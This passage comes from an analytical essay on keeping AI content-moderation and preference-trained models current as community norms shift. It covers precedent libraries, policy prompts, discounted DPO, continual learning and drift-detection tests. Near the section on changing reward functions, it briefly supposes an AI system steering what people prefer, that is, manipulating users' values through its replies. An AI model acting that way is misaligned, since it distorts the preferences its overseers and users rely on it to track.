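A small forum would struggle to build a library like Xiaohongshu's. CaseLaw's F1 fell from 83.8 with 40,000 precedents to 64.0 with 1,000. The mix of labels mattered too. When the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, F1 was 69.3, and the lowest recall for any level was 51.4%. Most forums have far more acceptable posts than unacceptable ones, so their moderators could not simply copy the archive into the library and would have to look for examples of the rarer kinds.

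Relabelling a much smaller set is still useful for testing. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, keeps a fixed set of posts that specialists have labelled. When Pinterest changes a policy, the specialists label the same posts again. The differences between the old and new labels show what the new policy changes in practice, before anyone alters a model. Pinterest then scores its human moderators and its models against the new labels.

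The company also runs two checks while the policy stays the same. It tests its models on newly added posts to see whether they can handle new kinds of content, and it repeats an old test with the same model, prompt and posts to catch technical faults. A forum that ran all three tests could tell a change in its rule from a change in its posts or its software. Tian and colleagues give no figures for how many labels a policy change typically affects. Their specialists apply a written policy, so they would not notice if users' views had moved away from it.

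### Giving a model the current rules

Moderators could avoid relabelling by putting the current rules in a model's prompt. If Stack Overflow decided to accept link-only answers again, its moderators would only need to edit one sentence of the prompt. This works if the model follows the prompt rather than the norms it learned in training.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to do this. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions. For some subjects they also made small edits, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same post could then appear in the training data with opposite labels, depending on the policy paired with it. A model that had only learned which posts look offensive would get many of these wrong. *SingGuard*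 (2026) similarly adds exemptions to a rule or changes its scope, then works out the correct label again.

CoPE had an F1 of 91 for hate speech and 73 for harassment on policies and posts that it had not seen in training. GPT-4o had 87 and 30, but it is now an old model. The labels came from a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, and people mainly checked the posts where the tool gave different answers to two wordings of the same policy. CoPE's scores therefore partly measure agreement with how GPT-4 applies each policy. On a public hate-speech dataset with labels from elsewhere, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84.

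General-purpose models often fail to follow a changed rule. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to judge whether requests to a chatbot were safe, then changed the definition of "safe". One new definition allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited any mention of sexual content. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. Leaving out the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had been relying on their training.

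The models could follow an unusual rule when it did not conflict with that training. Most of them made no mistakes when the only prohibited subject was ball sports. The models also changed their verdicts more than twice as often when asked to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions. A moderator might therefore get better results from neutral labels.

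In another experiment, Alloula and colleagues explained recent slang and events to the models without changing the definition of safety. On English prompts that depended on this knowledge, the explanations raised average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Prompts may correct better for language drift than for norm drift, because training strongly shapes what a model classifies as unsafe but not how it interprets a word it has never seen.

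Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, measured the same problem with images. They paired each of 265 images with several policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and prohibited under others. A nude photograph, for example, might be allowed on a medical education site and prohibited on a family one. Their main score uses pairs of policies that require opposite answers for the same image, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both answers right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while random guessing scores about 25%.

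Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%, GPT-5.4 45.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8%. A small model the researchers trained on such pairs scored 72.1%. Ordinary accuracy measures can hide the problem. One specialised safety model had an F1 of 59.2, the second highest among the existing open models, but got only 3.2% of the pairs right.

Specialised safety models may be particularly hard to redirect. *LPG* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted only the rule that a text had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model built for moderation, did so only 36% of the time. Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but a moderator who updates a prompt should still check that the decisions change as intended.

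### Instructions compared with examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. One prompt contained Bluesky's moderation policy, which is about 3,000 words long. The other contained ten posts that Bluesky had moderated for each type of violation, along with ten safe posts. The researchers compared the results with their own labels for all 4,000 posts.

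On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, too few to detect even a fairly large difference. But on two further sets with many more violations, the examples were ahead by only 0.01. The main practical difference was cost. Labelling posts with the examples cost 2.7 times as much as with the policy for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6.

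The choice of examples mattered more. The models did best with the most typical examples of each violation. When the researchers instead chose the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too many posts. This seems to contradict CaseLaw, which relies on the most similar posts. The likely reason is that CaseLaw's library includes safe precedents, which can outvote the others, while Bluesky's similar examples were all violations. The ten safe posts in the Bluesky test were not chosen for their similarity, so the models were rarely given an acceptable post that came close to breaking a rule.

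Majumdar and colleagues did not change the policy in their study, and they describe the effect of doing so as an open question. Their comparison shows that rules and examples can work about equally well when both are current. If Bluesky revised its policy, someone could edit the rules in minutes, but the old examples would still illustrate the old policy until someone replaced or relabelled them.

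### Objections to policy as a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt is a poor substitute for a community's own moderation, even if the model becomes more accurate. One technical reason they give is that a moderator's instructions rank below those of the company that developed the model, so a rule in a prompt is never the final authority. The experiments on changed definitions support their broader point that a written instruction does not guarantee the behaviour it describes.

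Their other arguments are about effects on the community. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and revise their rules as they learn from both. If a model takes over the routine decisions, moderators get less of this experience and may be slower to notice that members' expectations have changed. They may also rewrite rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues offer no experiment showing how often this happens, but CoPE's developers deliberately did something similar, revising each policy until their labelling tool gave nearly the same answers for two wordings of it.

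Rewriting a rule this way can make it clearer, but it can also leave out what members care about. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded any policy that required judging an author's intentions, and acknowledge that highly subjective rules may not be clear enough for their method. The r/Minecraft rule against "excessive" self-promotion would probably have failed their test. To make it pass, moderators might have to set a limit, such as two promotional posts a month, even if members have never judged self-promotion by counting posts.

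The critique also describes language models as backward-looking because they learn from past language. A library of precedents is backward-looking too until someone revises it, and Lu and colleagues say their system depends partly on how current the library is.

### Norms that nobody has written down

Suppose the members of a baking forum grow tired of replies that tell beginners to buy a better oven. No rule mentions these replies, so a prompt based on the rule page would not affect them. If the moderators notice the change and can describe it, they can add a sentence to the prompt, which would probably be enough for a norm this simple.

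Other norms are harder to describe. Spangher and colleagues, for example, found that explicit criteria missed part of what people preferred in humour. Precedents could help, because a moderator can label a joke as unwelcome without defining what is wrong with it. CaseLaw stores a reason for each label, but only the label counts in the vote. Retraining on recent preferences wouldn't require a definition either.

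Little direct evidence shows that precedents can supply what the written rules leave out. CaseLaw's labels all followed a written policy, with exemptions that experts had spelled out. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its system checks images against explicit safety rules, and the researchers added similar past cases to test whether they would help with judgements beyond the rules' literal text. Scores rose in all four areas tested, but the largest gains were only 2.4 points for advertising and 2.1 for construction. The gains might be larger in a community where more norms are unwritten.

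Updating precedents also depends on someone realising that a norm has changed. Xiaohongshu's moderators would know when to relabel, because the company would tell them about the new policy. On the baking forum, nobody would announce the change. Members might just stop upvoting replies about ovens, while hundreds of older ones stayed in the library labelled "acceptable". The model would retrieve those precedents for each new reply about ovens and, based on their labels, accept it.

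## Training on dated preferences and updating over time

Retraining on recent votes could solve the baking forum's problem without anyone having to notice or describe the change, because the newest preference pairs should reflect it. But discarding the older pairs may leave too little training data, and keeping them all means training mostly on the old norm.

### Discounting older preferences

Son and colleagues keep the whole record but give older pairs less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, uses a reward that depends on time:

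p(a ≻ a′ | x, t) = σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one addition, the period *t* in which people made the comparison. The same answer can therefore have a high reward in 2012 and a low one in 2026. The developer has judgements from periods 1 to T − 1 and wants the rewards for the present period, *T*. The loss is:

L(π) = Σ −γ^(T−t−1) log σ( margin )

The margin is the same as in ordinary DPO. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Judgements from the latest period have a weight of 1, those from the period before have a weight of γ, those from the period before that have a weight of γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

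Suppose a forum's judgements are spread evenly over 100 periods, and its norm changed at the start of period 81. In ordinary DPO, the 20 periods since the change carry 20% of the weight. If γ is 0.95, they carry (1 − 0.95²⁰)/(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 65%.

If 90% of judgements favoured a link-only answer over an explanation before the change and 10% did afterwards, ordinary DPO would estimate a 74% probability that people prefer the link. The discounted version would estimate 38%, so it would correctly rank the explanation first, but with much less confidence than members' current views justify.

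Discounting older judgements reduces precision if nothing has changed, because they are then as informative as the new ones. The table shows this trade-off. The third column gives the number of equally weighted periods that would be about as precise, calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where *w* is the weight of each period. The last column shows how long after a change the new judgements take to outweigh the old ones, if the forum already had a very long record.

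| Discount factor γ | Weight on newest 20 of 100 periods | Equivalent number of periods | Periods until new judgements outweigh old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 20% | 100 | As many as before the change |
| 0.99 | 29% | 92 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 39 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 19 | 7 |

Without discounting, the lag grows with the length of the archive, as in the earlier density example. With γ at 0.95, the lag is at most 14 periods for an archive of any length. That could mean 14 weeks or 14 years, so the choice of period matters as much as the choice of γ.

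The method also needs the date of each judgement, which a running vote total doesn't record. Using an answer's posting date instead would misdate every later vote. A forum could avoid this by recording how its scores change each month.

### The regret bound

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the expected reward of the best model for present preferences minus that of the trained model. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of:

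d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

Here *n* is the number of judgements and *d* is the number of features the model uses to score an answer. The variation budget, B_T, limits the sum of the changes in the ideal model's parameters from one period to the next, whether they come as one sudden change or many small ones.

The proof covers log-linear models, which score each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features, rather than whole language models. It assumes that the features and weights are limited in size and that only one set of weights fits the preferences in each period. It also requires the reference model to produce sufficiently varied answers and every period to have a minimum amount of data.

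The developer also has to know B_T, because the proof sets γ to 1 − √(B_T/(dT)). If nothing changes, B_T can be close to zero and the formula gives a γ close to 1. In one of the researchers' simulations, described below, the total movement is about 3.14, which gives a γ of about 0.94. A real forum would have no direct way to measure this movement.

The guarantee improves slowly with more data. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many judgements, while standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as many. Son and colleagues conclude that their result matches those of fixed-preference methods, but in their own comparison it matches only a method designed for noisy labels.

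The guarantee is also weak for a forum whose norms keep changing. In the proof, *n* grows in proportion to the number of periods. If norms change at a steady rate, B_T grows just as fast, and the bound rises over time. The bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than the square root of *n*.

### Experiments with simulated drift

The simplest simulation had 100 periods with 20 judgements in each. Preferences stayed the same for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed at their new values. Discounted DPO predicted more than 80% of test comparisons correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. An alternative that used only the most recent periods eventually did about as well with a window of 33 periods, but it learned more slowly and was more sensitive to the window's length.

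Son and colleagues then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model. They measured how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer, so guessing would score 50%.

One experiment used 10,000 pairs of answers with randomly assigned dates. One automatic reward model chose the preferred answer for pairs dated before a certain point, and a different one chose it for later pairs. When the change came late and affected most of the pairs, discounted DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard methods. When there was no change, it did as well as ordinary DPO. The loss of precision shown in the table therefore did little harm here, but it could matter more for a small forum, which might have far fewer than 10,000 pairs.

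Another experiment used survey answers on global issues. The training labels began with American opinions and gradually moved to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounted DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. The researchers drew the training labels at random in proportion to each country's answers. If they drew the test labels the same way, even a perfect model would have made some errors.

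They also tried adding the time period to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this made no meaningful difference. Adding a year to the prompt also did little in Daryani and colleagues' study of national values.

Telling a model what has changed may work better than telling it the date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on simulated users whose preferences had changed after an event such as a promotion. The users mentioned the event without saying what they now preferred. When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have by picking a wrong answer at random. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. The study concerns individual users. A forum could add such a sentence only if someone had already noticed that its norms had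 changed.

In their third experiment, Son and colleagues changed the preference from helpful answers to safe ones. For sudden changes, they set γ to 1 − log(100)/(100 − *c*), where *c* is the period when the change occurs. If *c* is 81, γ is about 0.76, and the periods since the change receive more than 99% of the weight. A developer who knew the date of the change that precisely could discard the older data. The other two Llama experiments are a fairer test because they used a γ of 0.95 throughout.

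The formula for the gradual version of this experiment appears to have its weights reversed. For periods 33 to 65, it gives the reward as:

r₀ × (t − 33)/33 + r₁ × (1 − (t − 33)/33)

Here r₀ is the helpfulness reward and r₁ is the safety reward. In period 33, the formula gives r₁ alone, so preferences jump to safety. They then drift back towards helpfulness until period 65 and jump to safety again in period 66. The formula probably contains a typing error. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it did not test a gradual shift. Discounting would probably still have helped, because both the printed and intended versions end with 35 periods of safety preferences. The survey experiment also tested gradual change.

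None of these experiments used a real community's changing votes. The first and third used random dates, so early and late questions covered the same subjects and preferences could change without language drift. In a real archive, discounting would also reduce the weight of subjects that members used to discuss more often, even if their judgement of those subjects had never changed.

### Methods that preserve earlier preferences

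Continual-learning methods address catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned before when it learns something new. For example, a model trained on this month's cooking questions might become worse at refusing dangerous requests.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, CPPO, whose developers split a dataset of Reddit post summaries in two. They trained a model on the first half, continued training it on the second half with reinforcement learning, and tested whether it still did well on the first.

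*COPR* (2024) presents a method that stores a sample of the data from each earlier task, along with target probabilities for the answers. To set the targets, the method multiplies the model's previous probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where *r* is a reward based on people's ranking of the answers and β controls the size of the change, then rescales the results to add up to one. When the model learns a new task, a penalty grows if the model moves further from the old targets than it was when the task began.

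This is a problem for a forum that has reversed a norm. Suppose a model initially gives a link and an explanation equal probability, and members prefer the link. With β set to 1, COPR's target for the link is 73%. If members later come to prefer the explanation, the same calculation starts from 73% and gives a new target of 50%, which makes the two answers equally likely but doesn't favour the explanation. If the old comparison is still stored, COPR also penalises the model for moving away from 73%.

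LifeAlign's objective is to do well on the current task and every previous one. Its first component changes the DPO loss to:

−(1 − s)² log s

*s* is the model's probability that people prefer the marked answer. If *s* is 0.9, the extra factor is 0.01, so the pair has little effect on training. If *s* is 0.1, the factor is 0.81. The researchers say that the factor stays close to 1 when *s* is near 0.5, but it is 0.25 at that point. The method also adds a random 20% of each task's data to a fixed-size store and mixes the stored pairs into training on later tasks.

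Stored pairs can have a disproportionate influence after a norm reverses. Suppose five new judgements favour the explanation for every stored one that favours the link. Ordinary DPO would settle on an 83% probability that people prefer the explanation, whereas LifeAlign's loss is lowest at about 65%. As the model learns the new norm, its predictions for the old pairs get worse, so the loss gives those pairs more weight.

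LifeAlign's second component changes the update that training on a new task makes to the model's weights. It keeps the strongest patterns in the update and compares them with the updates from earlier tasks. It then shrinks the part that overlaps with those earlier updates and keeps the rest. If learning to favour explanations meant only reversing the earlier update, the whole new update would overlap and the component would shrink all of it.

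These methods suit the tests their developers chose. COPR's benchmark combines general conversation, summaries of Reddit posts and film reviews, while LifeAlign's includes helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. A model that learns to be safe should still be able to summarise. *COPR* gives the example of a social media chatbot that follows current opinions without forgetting historical facts, but its method has no built-in way to tell an outdated opinion from a lasting fact.

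In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that methods for updating preferences must reweight competing preferences rather than treat everything a model has learned as equally reusable. A forum could still use stored preference pairs if its moderators first removed or relabelled those that the new norm had reversed, much as they would with precedents.

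### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting by date applies to every norm equally. A forum that has turned against link-only answers may still have the same rules on harassment, and it gains nothing by giving less weight to old judgements about harassment. With γ at 0.95, 100 periods of those judgements would be about as informative as 39 undiscounted periods.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a way to forget selectively. Its system uses a small neural network to predict how a particular person will rate each of several chatbot responses, shows one, and learns from the person's rating. It also tracks how uncertain its predictions are for different kinds of response and user. Normally, this uncertainty falls as ratings accumulate and never rises, so the system eventually stops trying alternatives.

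PEARL raises its uncertainty again when a prediction is more wrong than usual. Suppose its average recent error for someone is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts a rating of 0.8, but the person gives 0.3. Because the error of 0.5 is above the average, PEARL becomes less certain about similar combinations of user and response, but not about unrelated ones. Its average error for that person also rises to 0.38, which makes it more likely to try other responses for them.

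The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. To simulate a change, they inverted all the ratings given by some users, so that each of these users' favourite response became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best response would score 0.875.

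| Users with inverted ratings | Random choice | Never updated | Updated, always picks predicted best | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

Updating helped most when many users had changed. With three quarters of the ratings inverted, the system that never updated did worse than random choice. PEARL's advantage over ordinary updating was between two and five points. When nobody had changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and ordinary updating 0.684, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

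Methods that forget everything at the same rate did worse. With half of the users inverted, the best sliding-window system scored 0.560, barely above random choice, and one that steadily discounted its past confidence scored six points below PEARL. These systems discounted their confidence rather than the weight of each training example, so the result does not show how non-stationary DPO would compare.

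The researchers' main argument for PEARL is that usually only some of a person's preferences change. Someone may start to want longer answers but still care just as much about accuracy. But the researchers tested PEARL by reversing all of some users' preferences and leaving other users' preferences unchanged. The test is good evidence that PEARL can adapt to users who have changed, but weaker evidence that it can separate one person's outdated preferences from those that still hold.

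The human ratings collected for *HorizonBench* somewhat support the idea of partial change. Participants rated six preferences that they thought a planned event might affect, then rated them again after the event. In 17.5% of cases, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement could be noise like that in the kidney study.

Noise is also a problem for PEARL, which can react to a single unexpected rating. One unusual vote on a forum is weak evidence of what the community thinks, so a developer would need to wait for several similar votes. The developer would also need continuing feedback on the model's replies, which an old archive can't provide.

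### Whether new preference pairs change a model's values

Even correctly dated pairs may have little effect on what a model writes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed at different stages of training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

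The largest changes generally came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, became more supportive of immigration. The training data had similar leanings, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

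Further training on two popular sets of preference pairs usually changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which understates some of their results. One method, SimPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. With DPO, the changes on the three subjects they list were at most 13 points.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the training pairs, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions and differed in style or length. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO training that favoured the supportive answers raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, while training that favoured the opposing answers moved it only part of the way towards opposition. The older approach with a separate reward model hardly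 changed the model's opinions in either direction, probably because it penalises departures from the starting model.

The result concerns political opinions rather than forum norms, but it suggests that moderators could select more new pairs that differ on the changed norm. If only 200 of 10,000 recent pairs compare a link-only answer with an explanation, most of the training will give the model no information about that norm.

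The examples for supervised fine-tuning would need updating too. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on the dataset's preferred answers without discounting the older ones, so it had already learned to imitate answers that people preferred before the change. Their accuracy measure checks how the trained model ranks two existing answers relative to that starting model, but does not show which kind of answer the trained model would write. A forum should therefore read the model's new answers as well as check its rankings.

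### Which changes a model should follow

A developer who gives less weight to older preference pairs has decided that present preferences matter most. Son and colleagues relate this to two of the goals that Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. One goal is to prioritize the preferences people have at a particular time, here the present. The other is to keep to the preferences people had at the start. A model trained once and then released also keeps to those initial preferences, because its later users get answers based on what people wanted in the past.

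The word "influenceable" in the title refers to the further difficulty that a model's replies can change what people want. If a forum's model always gives short answers, members may come to prefer them. A developer who looked only at later votes would conclude that the model had matched the community's taste, when it had partly created that taste.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal model in *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project by Qiu and colleagues on changes in human moral values. The model treats people's values as a hidden state that changes over time and that an AI system can observe only indirectly. Someone has to decide how to score each sequence of values and actions, but because the score depends on the whole sequence, two systems that end up equally close to people's values can receive different scores if one of them got there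 by manipulating people.

The main argument for following a community's changes is that a developer has no obvious right to overrule those changes. A model that keeps last decade's norms also favours the members who liked them, some of whom may have left. For many norms, such as answer length or whether jokes are welcome, following the majority would do little harm even if it later changed its mind.

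Other changes are more dangerous to follow. For example, members of an eating-disorder forum might begin to reward advice on hiding weight loss. If a developer had trained a model on r/AskHistorians when its users were upvoting Holocaust denial, training on recent votes would have made the model favour it, while training on recent removals would have made the model reject it. Both kinds of data would have been current, so the developer could not have chosen between them by date alone. In Son and colleagues' third experiment, preferences moved from helpfulness to safety, but the same method would also have adapted a model to a move from safety to helpfulness.

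A reasonable compromise is to update some norms automatically and require human approval for others. A forum could let recent votes determine tone and length, but have moderators review any reversal on subjects such as self-harm or harassment before it affects training. This would delay some good changes and give more power to moderators, who don't always consult members.

### When a model's replies enter the archive

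A model that posts on a forum also adds to the data that developers will use to train its successor. Bhatia and colleagues mention a related concern, that relying on narrow sets of artificial training data could create feedback loops that entrench social biases.

Such a loop could slow a change in norms. Suppose 70% of a forum's accepted replies last year were in an old style. A model trained on them now writes half of the forum's replies, 70% of them in the old style. Members then change their minds, and only 30% of their own replies are in the old style. If all the replies stay up, the old style makes up 50% of this year's archive.

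A new model trained only on this year's replies would therefore use the old style half of the time. The old style's share of the archive would fall to 40% next year and 35% the year after, even though members' own use of it had dropped to 30% immediately. If models wrote nine tenths of the replies, the share in the first year would be 66% instead of 50%. Members might also copy the replies they see, which would slow the change further.

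Giving older data less weight can't solve this problem, because the model's replies are as recent as the members' and get the same weight. Votes would help if members rated replies in the old style lower. But if a model wrote every answer to a question in that style, voters would have no answer in the new style to choose, and the preference pairs made from their votes would contain no evidence of the new norm.

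A forum can label its own model's replies when it posts them, then leave those replies out of the next model's training examples while keeping members' votes on them. Replies that members copy from other chatbots are harder to identify.

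## How a change in norms can be detected

Someone has to notice that a norm has changed before a developer can relabel precedents or remove outdated preference pairs while keeping the rest of the archive.

Tests that use only the text of posts can't detect pure norm drift. Suppose a forum's members post the same mixture of links and explanations as last year but now reject the links. P(y|x) has changed but P(x) has not, so any statistic calculated from the posts alone will differ only by chance. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with data on 1.37 million loans. When Solozobov altered the recorded outcomes but not the applications, four monitors based on the applications and a credit model's scores showed a change of exactly zero in every period, because they never used the outcomes. For the same reason,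 a better encoder or a larger sample of posts would not help.

Tests on text can also wrongly indicate that norms have changed, because they detect changes in language even when members judge posts as they always have. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs gave a highly statistically significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

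### Comparing embeddings from two periods

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of embeddings differ. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the estimate as:

MMD² = α + β − 2γ

Here α is the average similarity between two posts from the earlier period, β is the same average for the later period, and γ is the average similarity between an earlier post and a later one. The similarity is a kernel like the one in the density formula, and its width is often the median distance between posts. If the two periods don't differ, posts are as similar across periods as within them, and the result is close to zero.

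To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, a researcher shuffles the dates among the posts and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level if the posts are exchangeable. Replies in the same thread tend to resemble one another, so the researcher would have to shuffle whole threads rather than individual posts.

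The test is more useful for studying norms when a researcher also applies it to accepted posts alone. In the earlier example, links are at position 0 and explanations at position 2, so two replies have a similarity of 1 if they share a style and 0.135 if they don't. Suppose members post equal numbers of each in both years. Moderators accept 80% of the links and 20% of the explanations in the first year, and the reverse in the second. MMD² is zero for all submitted replies. For the accepted ones, α and β are both 0.72 and γ is 0.41, so MMD² is 0.62.

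A difference between posts accepted at different times points to norm drift only if the submitted posts have stayed the same. The comparison also misses a change that affects all posts equally. If moderators began accepting half as many replies of every kind, the accepted ones would look the same as before, so researchers also need to check the overall acceptance rate. Both checks require an archive that keeps rejected posts, like the archive of newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied.

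A test that compares earlier and later posts can detect a change only once enough later posts have been collected. Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. A forum that ran it every week at the 5% significance level would average two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

### Alarms on a stream of decisions

Sequential tests check new decisions as they arrive. They can follow the removal rate for one kind of post, or the error rate of a classifier trained on older decisions. The CUSUM test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

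S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

For a forum, x_t could be the number of removals in the latest 100 comments and μ the usual number. The allowance *k* stops small fluctuations from adding up, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. A second total, with the signs reversed, can detect a fall in removals. According to *SPC slides 7*, lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, CUSUM suits small but lasting shifts because it uses recent history as well as the latest observation.

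Suppose moderators usually remove 5 comments in each batch of 100, *k* is 1 and *h* is 8. A batch with nine removals adds 3 to the total, and a batch with four subtracts 2. If the removal rate rises to 8%, the alarm comes after four or five batches on average. If the rate stays at 5%, chance produces a false alarm about once every 115 batches. Doubling *h* makes false alarms about 20 times rarer but nearly doubles the delay. These figures assume that removals are independent, but in practice they cluster in heated threads, which would make false alarms more common.

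The Page-Hinkley test is similar, but it compares each value with the average so far, so it doesn't require a known normal rate. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removes the need to choose a time scale. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many points, and compares the average before each split with the average after it. If the two differ by more than ε, it discards the older part:

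ε = √[ ln(4n/δ) / 2m ]

Here *n* is the number of results in the window, and δ limits the rate of false alarms. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes *m* as the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, but in the original method *m* is half that. With the original definition and δ set to 0.002, ADWIN needs about 1,570 decisions on each side of the split before a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60% reaches the threshold.

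These alarms often perform poorly even when the change is artificial and its date is known. For *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, on subjects such as electricity prices and forest cover. After a random point in each run, they gave every example of one class the label of another and left its features unchanged. This is close to pure norm drift, although none of the labels were a community's judgements. The table shows results for five of the detectors. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

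| Detector | F1, sudden change | Recall, sudden change | Recall, gradual change | Precision, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ABCD(X), features only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SEED, which also compares older and newer data, had the highest F1 for sudden label swaps, but more than three quarters of its alarms were false when the change was gradual. ABCD(X) does not use labels and detected none of the swaps, although it scored 0.98 when Cerqueira and colleagues rearranged the features instead.

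A forum might do better than this by leaving its classifier unchanged. The benchmark's classifier kept learning from the new labels, so its errors would have become less frequent as it adapted. An unchanged classifier would keep making mistakes, which would give the alarm a more lasting signal. But the benchmark supplied every label immediately, while a forum's moderators may take days to remove a comment. The forum would therefore have to wait a fixed time, such as a week, before counting a comment as accepted.

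The choice of classifier also affects how often a detector raises false alarms. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran a detector called DDM on the same artificial data with different classifiers. The average gap between false alarms was 238,456 examples with one classifier and 1,408 with another. A forum therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and would have to measure its own during a period when it believes its norms were stable. In the same paper, another detector, ADWIN, took an average of 405 to 603 examples to detect a gradual change and missed 20% to 40% of the changes.

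Xin and colleagues applied simpler alarms to toxic comments by comparing one recent batch with one older batch. The alarm on overall wording did not trigger, because the distance between the batches was 0.08 and the threshold was 0.30. Alarms on attacks against identity groups and on missed toxic comments did trigger. The researchers conclude that monitoring overall wording can miss changes that matter for safety. But their threshold was so high that the wording alarm also did not trigger when they switched to a different dataset of hate speech, collected to be hard for classifiers, where the distance was 0.28.

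The alarm on missed comments is also ambiguous. It measures the toxic comments that the classifier misses as a share of all comments, and this share rose by 1.2 percentage points. But the classifier caught almost the same share of toxic comments as before, so most of the rise probably came from a higher proportion of toxic comments in the recent batch. That proportion partly reflects how the researchers drew their sample.

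### Asking members to judge the same posts again

The most direct method is to show members a fixed set of posts at regular intervals. It works as follows:

1. The forum chooses posts that test particular norms, including borderline cases, and adds some control posts whose status nobody expects to change.
2. A random sample of members judges each post as acceptable or not, without seeing its score. Some posts appear twice, to measure random variation.
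3. The forum repeats this every six months with the same posts and instructions, using some returning members and some new ones.
4. For each norm, it compares the change in acceptance with the change for the control posts.

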